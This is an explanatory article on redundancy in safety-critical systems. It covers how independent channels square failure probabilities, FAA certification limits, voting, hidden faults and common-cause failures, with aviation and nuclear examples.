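# Redundancy and independent checks in safety-critical systems: when two protections square the probability of failure

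## What redundancy is and how rare failures are counted

In engineering, redundancy means having more components, people or programs than a task needs, so that one of them can fail without harm. An airliner with two engines can fly on one. A hospital has mains electricity and a backup generator. Any component, person or program that can do the safety task alone is called a channel, and a redundant system has at least one channel to spare.

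Engineers want spare channels because they sometimes need a system that fails far less often than any part they can build. In commercial aviation, for example, regulators certify an airliner only if each failure that would kill many of the people on board has a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years. No known engine, pilot or computer fails so rarely, yet a certified airliner depends on all three to fly. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators reason about reliability, argues that redundancy is what makes the billion-hour figure plausible, because it lets engineers argue for reliability far beyond what they could observe in a laboratory.

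### Per use, per hour, per flight

A failure probability means little without a unit. For a fire extinguisher, the natural unit is a use, because it either works or fails each time someone tries to use it. An engine runs continuously, so engineers count its failures per hour. Landing gear comes down once a trip, so it makes sense to count its failures per flight. The choice of unit can change how good a number looks. An engine that fails once in a million hours fails about once in a hundred thousand ten-hour flights.

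*System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aircraft regulator, on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe. It mostly states failure probabilities per flight hour. To calculate this figure, a manufacturer divides the probability of a failure on a flight of average length by that length in hours. The FAA gives the chance of a lavatory fire both ways, as 2.5 × 10^-7 per flight (one in four million) and 1.5 × 10^-7 per flight hour, which implies an average flight of about 1.7 hours.

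Dividing a failure's per-flight probability by the hours flown can make the failure look too rare on a long flight. Suppose a failure can happen only at landing, and does so in twelve landings out of a billion. On a twelve-hour flight the division gives one in a billion per hour, so a failure twelve times too likely would just pass, because the division counts hours in which it could not have happened. When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA therefore has the manufacturer divide the per-flight probability by one hour, however long the flight is.

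### The scale that ties severity to probability

The one-in-a-billion figure, usually written 10^-9, is the lowest permitted probability on a scale the FAA uses to sort failures by how bad their effects are. Each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10^-3 or less |
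| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 or less |

The scale rates failure conditions, meaning states of the aircraft such as the loss of all thrust. Downer writes that the FAA demands the billion-hour figure of every safety-critical element, but the guidance is looser than that about individual elements and stricter about their combinations. An engine may fail much more often than once in a billion hours, as long as the failures that would bring the aircraft down do not. This removes a good part of the puzzle, because nobody has to build an engine that reliable.

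Building one would generally not be enough either. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and tells designers to assume that any single component will fail on any given flight, however improbable that is. It allows only narrow exceptions. If the manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure, so two engines with a common weakness may count as one.

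The 10^-9 figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were working out standards for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, so they set a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all system failures combined. Adding up every possible hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-9 per hour. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values since because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. The tenth and the hundred were both rough assumptions, so the 10^-9 is not a measurement.

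Airbus says its A320neo family of short- and medium-haul airliners has flown more than 44 million hours over more than 20 million flights. In that time, a catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit would have had about a 4 per cent chance of occurring at least once. A hundred such conditions would have produced four or five catastrophes on average. A fleet can therefore meet the limit and still have accidents, and the FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

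Accident counts suggest that systems do better than the limit allows. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025 and 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. If those flights were about as long as the A320neo's, there was roughly one fatal accident per ten million hours. The Concorde regulators allowed that rate for system failures alone, but the 2025 figure includes accidents from every cause. The comparison is rough, because eight is a small number and the flight length is assumed, but it suggests that most airliners either have fewer than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions at the limit or keep the probability of each well below it.

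### Parts in series and parts in parallel

Whether ordinary parts can make an extremely reliable system depends on how they are combined. Parts are in series, like the links of a chain, when the failure of any one makes the whole system fail. If each part's probability of failure is small, the system's probability of failure is roughly the sum of them all, so every added part increases it. Downer notes that a modern airliner has over a million parts. If they were all in series, and each failed only once in a billion hours, the aircraft would still fail about once every thousand hours, or several times in two years for a busy airliner.

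Parts are in parallel when the whole fails only if all of them do. Two engines are in parallel for keeping the aircraft flying. An aircraft with two engines is about twice as likely to have an engine fail as an aircraft with one, but it is much less likely to lose all power, which is the failure condition at the bottom of the scale.

"Series" and "parallel" describe how failures affect the system, so a drawing of the layout can mislead. Suppose a gas pipe has two shut-off valves, one after the other. If the danger is gas that nobody can stop, the valves are in parallel, because either can stop it. If the danger is a boiler that goes out in winter, they are in series, because one valve stuck shut is enough to cause it. Adding the second valve makes the first danger less likely and the second slightly more likely. It therefore helps to ask which failure the channels are meant to prevent before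 counting them.

### A reliable whole from unreliable parts

The idea that a machine could be more reliable than its components was once surprising. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out when this is possible. Computers of the time contained thousands of vacuum tubes, each of which occasionally gave a wrong output. In a long calculation, such errors accumulate until the answer is no better than a coin toss.

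Von Neumann's first remedy was to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept any result that at least two of them gave. If each machine is wrong one time in a hundred and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in ten thousand. If the component that takes the vote errs with probability ε, and each machine errs with probability at most η, the voted result is wrong with probability at most about ε + 3η². Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only a bound of ε + 3η. This is larger than η, the bound for one machine alone, so it does not ensure that voting helps.

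The formula also has a limit, because a machine that sends its answer down a single wire cannot be more reliable than the last component on that wire, here the voter. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying every signal on a bundle of thousands of wires. A bundle was read as yes if at least 93 per cent of its wires were live and as no if at most 7 per cent were. Anything in between was a malfunction. For components that err once in 200 operations, he estimated the chance of a malfunction at about 3 in 100 with bundles of 1,000 wires and a few in ten billion with bundles of 10,000.

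Unreliable parts can therefore form a reliable whole, but this may take many copies. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 tubes, meant to run eight hours between errors, would need about 14,000 copies of everything, which he called impractical for the technology of the day. Aircraft designers need only two, three or four channels because theirs are far more reliable than the components in his estimate, which made one error in 200 operations. Von Neumann also assumed that every component errs with the same fixed probability, whatever its history and surroundings, an assumption he called "unrealistic".

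### Duplicates, backups, checkers and diversity

Three identical machines that vote are only one way of arranging protection, and the word redundancy often covers several others that behave quite differently.

A duplicate works at the same time as the original and can keep doing the job if the original fails. A second alarm clock is a duplicate, and so is an airliner's second engine. Because the original and the duplicate are both always working, people usually notice when either one fails.

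Some backups stay idle until the main channel fails, like the spare tyre in a car or a hospital's generator. Staying idle reduces wear, but moisture or vibration can still damage the equipment, as Downer points out, or it may have been faulty when it was installed. A failure that nobody notices until the backup is tested or needed is a hidden fault. For example, few drivers discover a flat spare before they have a puncture. An idle backup also needs a person or device to detect that the main channel has failed and switch over.

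An independent checker detects errors in a task and stops or corrects them, without doing the task itself. A proofreader may be unable to write a novel and still catch the misspelt names in one. In a lift, the overspeed governor tracks the car's speed and triggers the brakes if the car descends too fast, but it cannot raise the car. A checker's effectiveness depends on its coverage, the share of errors it detects in time.

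Any of these can be built with diversity, which means making the channels differently so that they do not share weaknesses. A traveller who carries both cash and a bank card has diversity, because they can still pay in cash if a card reader is broken. The DC-10, a three-engined airliner, had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, and the manufacturer drove their pumps from power sources of different designs. Two copies of the same program have no diversity, because both contain the same faults.

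Defence in depth puts several protections one behind another, usually of different kinds, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. For example, a house's protections against fire may include sound wiring, a smoke alarm, an extinguisher and a second way out. Redundancy is one of eleven techniques the FAA lists in its guidance for keeping a failure from becoming a catastrophe. Others include keeping systems physically apart, warning the crew, limiting the damage from a failure, and leaving margins for the unforeseen. The FAA adds that any one of these techniques alone is "seldom adequate".

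The FAA's definition of redundancy, having "more than one independent means" of doing something, includes independence. Keeping the two ideas separate is safer, because plenty of equipment has spare channels that fail together. Let p be the probability that one channel fails, stated per use, per hour or per flight, and let q be the probability that the second channel fails given that the first has failed. If the first failure doesn't change the second channel's probability of failing, the channels are independent and q is the second channel's p. Two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket are not independent. When one goes silent in the night, the most likely reason may be a power cut, which would silence the other too, and in that case q is close to one.

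## Why two independent protections square the failure probability

Suppose the two alarm clocks run on separate batteries, and each fails to ring on one morning in a hundred. Over 10,000 mornings, the first clock fails on about 100. If the clocks are independent, the second is no more likely to fail on those mornings than on any others, so it fails on about one of those 100. The sleeper therefore oversleeps about once in 10,000 mornings.

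Two channels fail together with probability p × q, where p is the probability that the first channel fails and q is the share of those failures in which the second fails too. This holds whether or not the channels are independent. If they are independent and alike, q equals p, and the product is p². Downer gives the example of parts that each fail with a probability of 0.0001 over some period. Two such parts, if independent, fail together with a probability of 0.00000001, or one in a hundred million, and engineers can calculate this figure without testing the pair.

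The two probabilities have to cover the same period of use. Suppose that each of two engines fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and that both work at take-off. On a one-hour flight, each has a failure probability of 10^-5, so the probability that both fail is 10^-10. On a ten-hour flight, each has a failure probability of 10^-4, so the probability that both fail is 10^-8, or 10^-9 per hour. The longer flight is ten times as risky per hour because there is more time for the second engine to fail after the first.

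### Large gains need rare failures

If a second channel fails with probability q when the first has failed, adding it lowers the probability of failure from p to p × q, a reduction by a factor of 1/q. When the channels are independent and equally likely to fail, q equals p, so the factor is 1/p and the probability of failure becomes p².

| Probability that one channel fails | Probability that both fail | Risk divided by |
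|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 10,000 |

Duplication does little for a poor protection. It would take 27 independent channels that each fail half the time to match two that each fail once in 10,000 uses. Halving the failure probability of each channel in a pair cuts the probability that both fail to a quarter.

The large gains are also the most sensitive to dependence between the channels. If each channel fails once in 10,000 uses, but q, the probability that the second fails when the first has failed, is one in a hundred, both fail together once in a million uses. That is a hundred times as often as p² suggests. For channels that fail half the time, squaring can understate the risk by a factor of two at most, because q cannot exceed one.

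### What squaring assumes

Aviation rules often called for duplicate parts on intuition, and *The Arithmetic of Airworthiness*, a paper on aircraft reliability, judges that on the whole the intuition was sound. The figure p² asks for more than intuition, because it is right only if five things are true:

- Either channel can do the job alone.
- The channels fail independently.
- Someone notices a failed channel and repairs it before the other one fails.
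- The extra channel brings no new danger.
- The value of p is known, which is hard to achieve when failures are too rare to count.

If a shared cause can disable both channels, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a figure. The National Research Council's *Probability and Reliability Analysis* (1998), an appendix to a US report on aircraft safety, notes that assuming independence gives too high a figure for parts in series, because failures that coincide bring the system down only once. The assumption therefore tends to err on the safe side for parts in series but on the dangerous side for parts in parallel.

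### When one channel cannot do the job

Two tyres side by side share a load, so the failure of one can cause the other to fail. In an archived post on the Usenet discussion network, Henry Spencer wrote that if one of the Space Shuttle's main tyres failed at the worst moment of a landing, the extra load would very probably burst the other tyre on that side. If each tyre failed at that moment on one landing in a thousand, and either failure always burst the other tyre, both would burst on about two landings in a thousand, rather than the one in a million expected if the failures were independent.

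A channel may also depend on other equipment. A pilot flying on one engine has to use the rudder to counter the uneven thrust. Downer points out that if the rudder's hydraulics fail at the same time as an engine, the aircraft is in danger even though the other engine still runs. A calculation that counts only engines leaves out this combination, and Downer doubts that anyone could calculate all such combinations.

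A system with N channels that can lose f of them fails when f + 1 have failed. If each channel fails independently with a small probability p, the probability that the system fails is about C × p^(f+1), where C is the number of ways to choose f + 1 channels out of N. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, guidance from an industry group for safety engineers, uses this formula for systems of any size. For example, a four-engined aircraft that needs two engines can lose two, but losing a third would bring it down. There are four ways to choose three engines out of four, so the probability is about 4p³.

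### Voting

A second engine protects well against an engine that stops, because the stopped engine does not interfere with the working one. An instrument that gives wrong readings is harder to protect against. If two altimeters show different heights, the pilot knows that one is wrong but not which. With three, the pilot can rely on the two that agree. Von Neumann proposed the same remedy for faulty computers.

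This two-out-of-three voting fails with a probability of about 3p², because there are three possible pairs of channels and both channels in a pair are wrong with probability p². The exact figure is 3p² − 2p³, because adding up the pairs counts the case of three wrong channels three times instead of once. At p = 0.0001, the probability is about three in a hundred million. A pair in which either channel is enough would fail a third as often, but the voting trio still fails about 3,300 times less often than a single channel. Voting gives no benefit when each channel is wrong half the time, because the majority is then also wrong half the time, and it makes matters worse when each channel is wrong more often than that.

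Designers can also hold more votes. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) studies voting between small parts inside a computer. Suppose a computer fails in one run out of a hundred. Three copies with a single vote on the final answer fail in about three runs out of 10,000. Now divide each copy into ten equal sections and hold a vote after each. Each section fails once in a thousand runs, so each trio of sections fails about three times in a million. The whole machine then fails about three times in 100,000 runs, a tenth as often as with a single vote.

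However, a machine with ten votes needs ten voters, each of which can fail. If each voter fails once in 10,000 runs, the machine with ten votes fails about ten times in 10,000 runs, while the machine with one vote fails only about four times. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore also calculated the effects of imperfect voters, and compared their calculations with component failures that they simulated on an IBM 704 computer.

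### Missed dangers and false alarms

A protection can fail by doing nothing in an emergency, or by acting when there is no emergency. For example, smoke detectors might each miss one fire in a hundred and give a false alarm on one night in a thousand, with all these errors independent.

| Arrangement | Fires missed | Nights with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
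| Two, and either can sound the alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Two, and both must detect smoke | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three, and any two must detect smoke | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Two detectors can square the probability of one type of error, but this roughly doubles the probability of the other. Three detectors connected to a voter make both errors much rarer than they are with a single detector.

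The best arrangement depends on how bad each error is. A false fire alarm empties a building for half an hour, so most people would accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed fires. In other settings a false alarm can be as bad as a missed danger. Downer cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's finding that false indications from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly set off nuclear wars.

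Frequent false alarms can also cause people to miss real dangers. In 1989, the pilots of a British Midland airliner shut down the wrong engine before crashing at Kegworth in England. According to Downer, the vibration gauges showed the mistake, but the pilot disregarded them because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable. The FAA asks manufacturers to design warnings that detect as many real failures and raise as few false alarms as possible.

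### Hidden faults

If nobody repairs failed units, redundancy helps little over long periods. A unit with a constant failure rate might last 100,000 hours on average. In a pair of such units, the first failure comes after 50,000 hours on average, because either unit can fail. The survivor has not worn out, so it lasts another 100,000 hours on average. The pair therefore lasts 150,000 hours on average, only 50% longer than a single unit.

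A voting trio does even worse, lasting on average five sixths as long as a single unit. Its first failure comes after about 33,000 hours on average, and the second, which leaves it without a majority, about 50,000 hours later. *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of university course notes, derives the same fraction and uses it to warn against judging a system by its mean life alone. Over ten hours, though, a single unit has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, while the trio has a three in 100 million chance. Redundancy protects well for short periods, and repair turns a long life into a series of short periods. Electronic Design's *Redundancy Promises High Reliability* recommends parallel units for equipment on the ground, where technicians can service one while another takes over, but not for satellites.

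A fault can't be repaired until someone knows about it. Downer describes the rudder control of the Boeing 737, which had a main sliding part and a second in reserve. In 1995, the FAA criticised the design because the aircraft rarely used the second slide, so it could fail without anyone noticing. The aircraft might then fly for a long time with no protection if the first slide also failed.

A hidden fault matters more the longer it can stay hidden. Suppose that a main channel and its backup each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and that mechanics test the backup every 1,000 hours. The probability that the backup has failed rises from almost zero just after a test to about 1 per cent just before the next one, and averages 0.5 per cent over the interval. This average is q, the probability that the backup has already failed when the main channel fails, so both are lost at a rate of 10^-5 ×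 0.005, or 5 × 10^-8 per hour. If the crew knew before every one-hour flight that both channels worked, the rate would be 10^-10 per hour, 500 times lower.

The reliability of the channels and the independence of their failures are the same in both cases. The calculation needs the average probability that the backup is out of action, 0.005, rather than its probability of failing in any one hour, 0.00001. The 61508 Association writes this average as λT/2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests.

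| When someone checks the backup | Average q | Both channels lost, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before every one-hour flight | 0.001% | 10^-10 |
| Every 10 hours | 0.0055% | 5.5 × 10^-10 |
| Every 100 hours | 0.05% | 5 × 10^-9 |
| Every 1,000 hours | 0.5% | 5 × 10^-8 |
| Never, over 50,000 hours | 21% | 2 × 10^-6 |

Testing a backup ten times as often helps about as much as making it ten times as reliable, and is often cheaper. An alarm that reports a fault immediately is better still. If the repair then takes a day, the backup is unavailable only 0.024 per cent of the time.

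These figures hold only if the test finds every fault. Suppose it misses a tenth of them, and mechanics replace the backup only after 50,000 hours. The missed faults then disable the backup for an average of 2.5 per cent of the time, about five times as long as the faults the test finds, and testing more often would not reduce that 2.5 per cent.

Hidden faults can also make q larger than the second channel's average probability of failure, even when neither channel affects the other. For example, two emergency valves may sit idle until there is an accident, with mechanics testing both on the same day every 1,000 hours. If each valve has a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour, it is out of action 0.5 per cent of the time on average. The probability that both are out of action averages 3.3 in 100,000, not the 2.5 in 100,000 that squaring gives, because the probability of failure peaks for both valves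 at the same time, just before the next test. For failure rate λ and test interval T, the average for both is λ²T²/3, not λ²T²/4. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* derives the same factor of one third for two aircraft parts that go unchecked over the same interval. If the mechanics tested the valves alternately, 500 hours apart, the figure would fall to 2.1 in 100,000 with no extra tests.

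Until 2024, FAA regulations did not prevent a manufacturer from certifying an airliner in which a hidden fault and one more failure would cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, still allows such designs, but under three conditions. The manufacturer must show that further protection against the combination is impractical. Once the hidden fault is present, the probability of the catastrophe must be about 10^-5 per flight hour or less. The probability that the hidden fault is present must be no more than one in 1,000.

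The product of the two limits is 10^-8 per hour, ten times the rate the FAA permits for a catastrophic failure condition. A manufacturer that only just meets one limit must therefore do ten times better on the other. In the FAA's example, if the second failure has a rate of 10^-5 per hour, the probability of the hidden fault must stay below one in 10,000. If the backup also fails at 10^-5 per hour, it must be checked every ten hours.

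The FAA first proposed the limit of one in 1,000 for every hidden fault that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to a fault that needed three or four others to do any harm. The product rule supports the objection, because a catastrophe becomes much less likely with each further independent failure it requires. The FAA kept the limit as a requirement only where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe.

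The FAA accepts longer intervals between checks that would require complex or invasive work between flights, because mechanics might make mistakes during that work. It would rather have a device monitor a channel and report its failure than have people check the channel on a schedule.

### When an extra channel adds danger

A failing channel can also destroy the whole system. An engine can explode and destroy the aircraft even if every other engine is still running, so each added engine increases this risk. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails independently on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten destroys the aircraft. Each engine therefore destroys the aircraft on 1 per cent of flights and stops without damaging anything else on another 9 per cent.

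With two engines, the probability that at least one destroys the aircraft is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. The probability that both stop without destroying it is 0.09², or 0.81 per cent. The aircraft is therefore lost on 2.8 per cent of flights. With four engines, all four almost never stop, but the probability that at least one destroys the aircraft rises to 3.94 per cent, so the total probability of loss is just under 4 per cent.

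| Engines | An engine destroys the aircraft | All engines simply stop | Total loss per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 9.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.81% | 2.80% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.07% | 3.04% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.01% | 3.95% |

The second engine is well worth having, because it removes about eight percentage points of one risk and adds only one point of the other. The third removes less than one point and adds about one, so it does slightly more harm than good.

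Extra engines are even harder to justify when engines are reliable. If engines fail independently at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and flights last an hour, two engines both fail with a probability of 10^-10. A third engine cannot remove more risk than that, and it adds more than it removes if even one engine failure in 50,000 destroys the aircraft. According to Downer, Boeing has made a similar argument that its 777 is safer with two engines than it would be with four, though with very different probabilities from those of the imaginary aircraft. Because Boeing had a commercial interest in this conclusion, the argument needs to be supported by real failure rates.

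The FAA's usual calculation mostly leaves out the danger that an extra engine brings. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic and the limit of 10^-9 per hour do not apply to engines that burst and throw out debris. The FAA covers these failures in separate rules. Downer mentions one of the precautions, a casing strong enough to contain the fragments of a broken fan blade.

Extra channels also need equipment to choose between them, and that equipment can fail. Electronic Design reports that the Courier communications satellite was lost when the device that selected between two of its redundant systems broke down.

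The same reasoning applies when the channels are people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this might make the plants less secure, partly because any guard could be working with the thieves. If one guard in 10,000 would do so, the probability that a force includes at least one such guard is about one in 1,000 for a force of ten and about one in 100 for a force of a hundred.

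In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn agreed that extra guards can do harm, and cited interviews suggesting that new security measures at some plants had made guards feel less like valued members of a team. Bunn argued that these concerns call only for careful thought about the size of the force, and that enlarging it could still bring a substantial benefit. The engine example supports this, since the second engine made the aircraft much safer even though it could explode. Whether another guard helps depends on how many there already are, and on how the risk of a traitor compares with the risk that the present force would fail to stop an attack.

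## How shared causes limit what redundancy can do

Squaring the probability of failure assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that the probability of both failing equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) use this definition in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, a study of equipment failures at American nuclear power plants. Under this definition, two pumps that share no parts are still dependent if the same frost can stop both.

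A correlation coefficient, r, expresses how strongly the failures of two similar channels go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if neither channel ever fails without the other. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the squared probability, and the second is the increase due to dependence. At p = 10^-4 and r = 0.01, the second term is about 10^-6, a hundred times the first, and q is about 1 per cent.

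Here even a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the probability that both channels fail, though in most fields a correlation of 0.01 would be too small to matter. Testing would hardly reveal even a correlation of 0.01. In a million trials of the pair, each channel would fail about a hundred times, and both would fail together about once. Downer points out that engineers who test a pair as a single system run into the same practical limits that redundancy was supposed to help them escape.

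Harsh conditions make channels dependent, just as testing two idle valves on the same day does, because both channels are most likely to fail at the same times. Suppose that one day in a thousand is harsh. Each channel fails with a probability of 5 per cent on a harsh day and 0.005 per cent on any other, and on any given day the two fail independently. Each channel's average daily failure probability is then about 10^-4. Both fail on about 2.5 days in a million, which is 250 times the square of that average, and nearly all of those days are harsh.

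*Common Cause Failures* (2008), R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' notes for a course on aircraft safety, describes an airliner with three channels for generating electricity. Each channel failed on about 9.5 flights in 10,000. If the channels had been independent, all three would have failed on about one flight in a billion (8.6 × 10^-10). In service, the aircraft lost all three several hundred times as often. The three channels therefore protected it little better than two independent ones would have, since two would fail together on about one flight in a million. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates found a similar gap for hydraulic systems and attributed some of it to hidden faults, but most of it to shared causes.

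### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or condition makes two or more channels fail. In the 1970s, nuclear safety engineers developed the beta-factor model, a simple way to include such failures in a calculation. It is still the most commonly used model for the automatic safety systems of industrial plants, according to Rahimi and Rausand (2013) in *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system*.

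The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause which also disables the other channel. The remaining failures are independent. Two channels then fail together with this probability:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

At p = 10^-4 and β = 5 per cent, shared causes add 5 × 10^-6 to the probability that both channels fail, and coincidences add only 9 × 10^-9. The pair fails about 500 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, and only about one double failure in 550 is a coincidence. When failures are this rare, q is almost exactly β, and making each channel more reliable barely changes it.

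The same calculation for more channels, again with p = 10^-4 and β = 5 per cent, shows how quickly the benefit runs out.

| Identical channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 5% | Risk removed by the last channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-4 | 10^-4 | – |
| 2 | 10^-8 | 5.009 × 10^-6 | 95% |
| 3 | 10^-12 | 5.000 × 10^-6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 10^-16 | 5.000 × 10^-6 | 0.00002% |

Adding channels cannot reduce the failure probability below βp, because a cause that disables every channel disables the extra ones too. Jones (2025), a NASA engineer, argues in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little, and puts the typical share of common-cause failures at a tenth. According to *Probability of failure of the safety function* (Iddir, 2024), the international reliability standard ISO 12489 contains a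 similar warning that, in practice, engineers cannot keep lowering a system's failure probability just by adding units.

A third channel is still worth having if the channels are unreliable, because many double failures are then coincidences that a third channel can protect against. If each channel fails one time in ten and β is 5 per cent, two fail together on 1.4 per cent of uses and three on 0.6 per cent. The third channel adds little once p, the probability that a channel fails, is well below β.

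Better parts also help less once shared causes dominate. Halving p then halves the probability of a double failure instead of quartering it, and halving β also halves it.

### Measured values of beta

The most detailed records come from American nuclear plants, which have many spare pumps, valves and generators. Analysts read the plants' failure reports and look for cases in which a single cause made two or more components in the same system fail or deteriorate within a limited time. They give partial failures less weight and estimate what share of all failure events disabled a whole group of components. Ma and Kvarfordt put this share at 2 per cent for groups of two from 1997 to 2015, half the figure for 1991 to 2005.

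That 2 per cent can mean a q of 2 or 4 per cent, depending on how staff test the equipment. Suppose they test both pumps of a pair together and find 98 single failures, 49 in each pump, and two double failures. Each pump has failed 51 times, and on two of those occasions the other had failed too, so q is about 4 per cent. If they instead test one pump at a time, and check the other only when they find a failure, the same counts give a q of 2 per cent, because two of the 100 checks found a second failure. Standard American guidance treats the two ways of testing separately, as Degonish (2026) notes in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*.

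*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) recommended betas of 11 to 20 per cent for different types of equipment in the Norwegian oil and gas industry. A 2013 handbook had given 5 to 7 per cent. Earlier figures for the industry had come mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. For the 2015 study, the researchers and staff from six installations went through about 12,000 maintenance reports and picked out the dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had missed. Of 279 such failures in shutdown valves, 68 shared a cause with other failures.

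The table uses each share from these two studies as β and compares the failure probability of a pair of channels with p², at p = 10^-4.

| Equipment | Share with a shared cause | Double failures, relative to squaring |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors: pumps that fail to start | 1.1% | 110 times |
| US reactors: all failures to respond when needed | 1.3% | 130 times |
| US reactors: all failures while running | 2.2% | 220 times |
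| US reactors: water intake screens blocked in extreme conditions | 15% | 1,500 times |
| Norwegian oil and gas: shutdown valves | 12% | 1,200 times |
| Norwegian oil and gas: gas and fire detectors | 15% | 1,500 times |
| Norwegian oil and gas: fire dampers | 20% | 2,000 times |

Part of the gap between the two industries probably comes from how they count shared failures. The American analysts count failures as shared only if the components belong to the same system. Hauge and colleagues also counted valves that failed at the same time in different parts of an installation, even if neither was a backup for the other. They allowed for this by recommending values well below the raw shares, such as 12 per cent for shutdown valves instead of 24.

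The estimate of beta also depends on the formula used. In the Norwegian study, 41 level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, failed singly, and 13 failed in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two of them. Dividing 13 by the total of 54 gives a beta of 24 per cent. Counting each shared event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 6 out of 47, or 13 per cent. A formula that allows for the number of transmitters exposed to each event gives 18 per cent, but the researchers had to guess how many were exposed.

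Designers of a new plant have no failures to count, so they estimate beta with a questionnaire. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as separation, staff training and climate control. For sensors and valves it gives a beta between 1 and 10 per cent. Hauge and colleagues recommend only values above that range. They also object that designers must usually improve several answers before the result changes, so a designer who moves two components further apart may see no benefit in the calculation.

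American plants now have so few shared failures that these failures are becoming harder to estimate. Ma and Kvarfordt list 164 events in the five years from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. The number that completely disabled a group of components fell from 25 to two. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortage of events as one of the biggest problems for future estimates and suggests that analysts may need a new method.

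### Where the beta-factor model goes wrong

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel, but in practice it may stop only two pumps out of four. In the American data, the share of failure events that disable the whole group is 2 per cent for two components, 0.5 per cent for three and 0.25 per cent for four. Depending on how staff test the equipment, a third component therefore lowers the risk of losing the whole group by a factor of about three to four and a half, and a fourth by a factor of less than two. These reductions are much larger than in the table of identical channels above, where the third channel removed almost none of the risk, but far smaller than the factor of 10,000 that independence would give. The figures for three and four components are uncertain because analysts partly infer them from events in groups of other sizes.

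Beta is also a share of total failures, so it rises when engineers make parts more reliable without removing shared causes. Suppose again that p is 10^-4 and β is 5 per cent. If engineers halve the independent failures, p falls to 5.25 × 10^-5. Shared failures stay at 5 × 10^-6, which is now 9.5 per cent of the total. An analyst who still used 5 per cent would predict only about half the true number of double failures.

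Hauge and colleagues deliberately excluded failures that spread from one component to another, which are hard to identify in maintenance reports. A beta measured this way can therefore be smaller than q, which includes every reason the second channel might fail after the first.

Engineers also can't tell from beta what to fix. Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. If sand wears out two valves of the same type in the same pipe, the sand is the root cause, and the valves' shared type and location are the coupling factor. Engineers can filter out the sand, move one valve, or replace one with a different type. The best choice depends on how the failure reaches both channels.

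### Damage that spreads

In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, burst in flight over Iowa. The two wing engines still provided enough thrust, but fragments of the tail engine cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the control surfaces. They steered by varying the power of the wing engines and crash-landed at Sioux City. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

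Each hydraulic system had its own pumps and fluid supply. According to Downer, the industry had considered a triple hydraulic failure impossible and had not trained pilots for it. Using differently designed power sources for the pumps gave no protection, because all three systems' lines ran through the tail, close to the engine.

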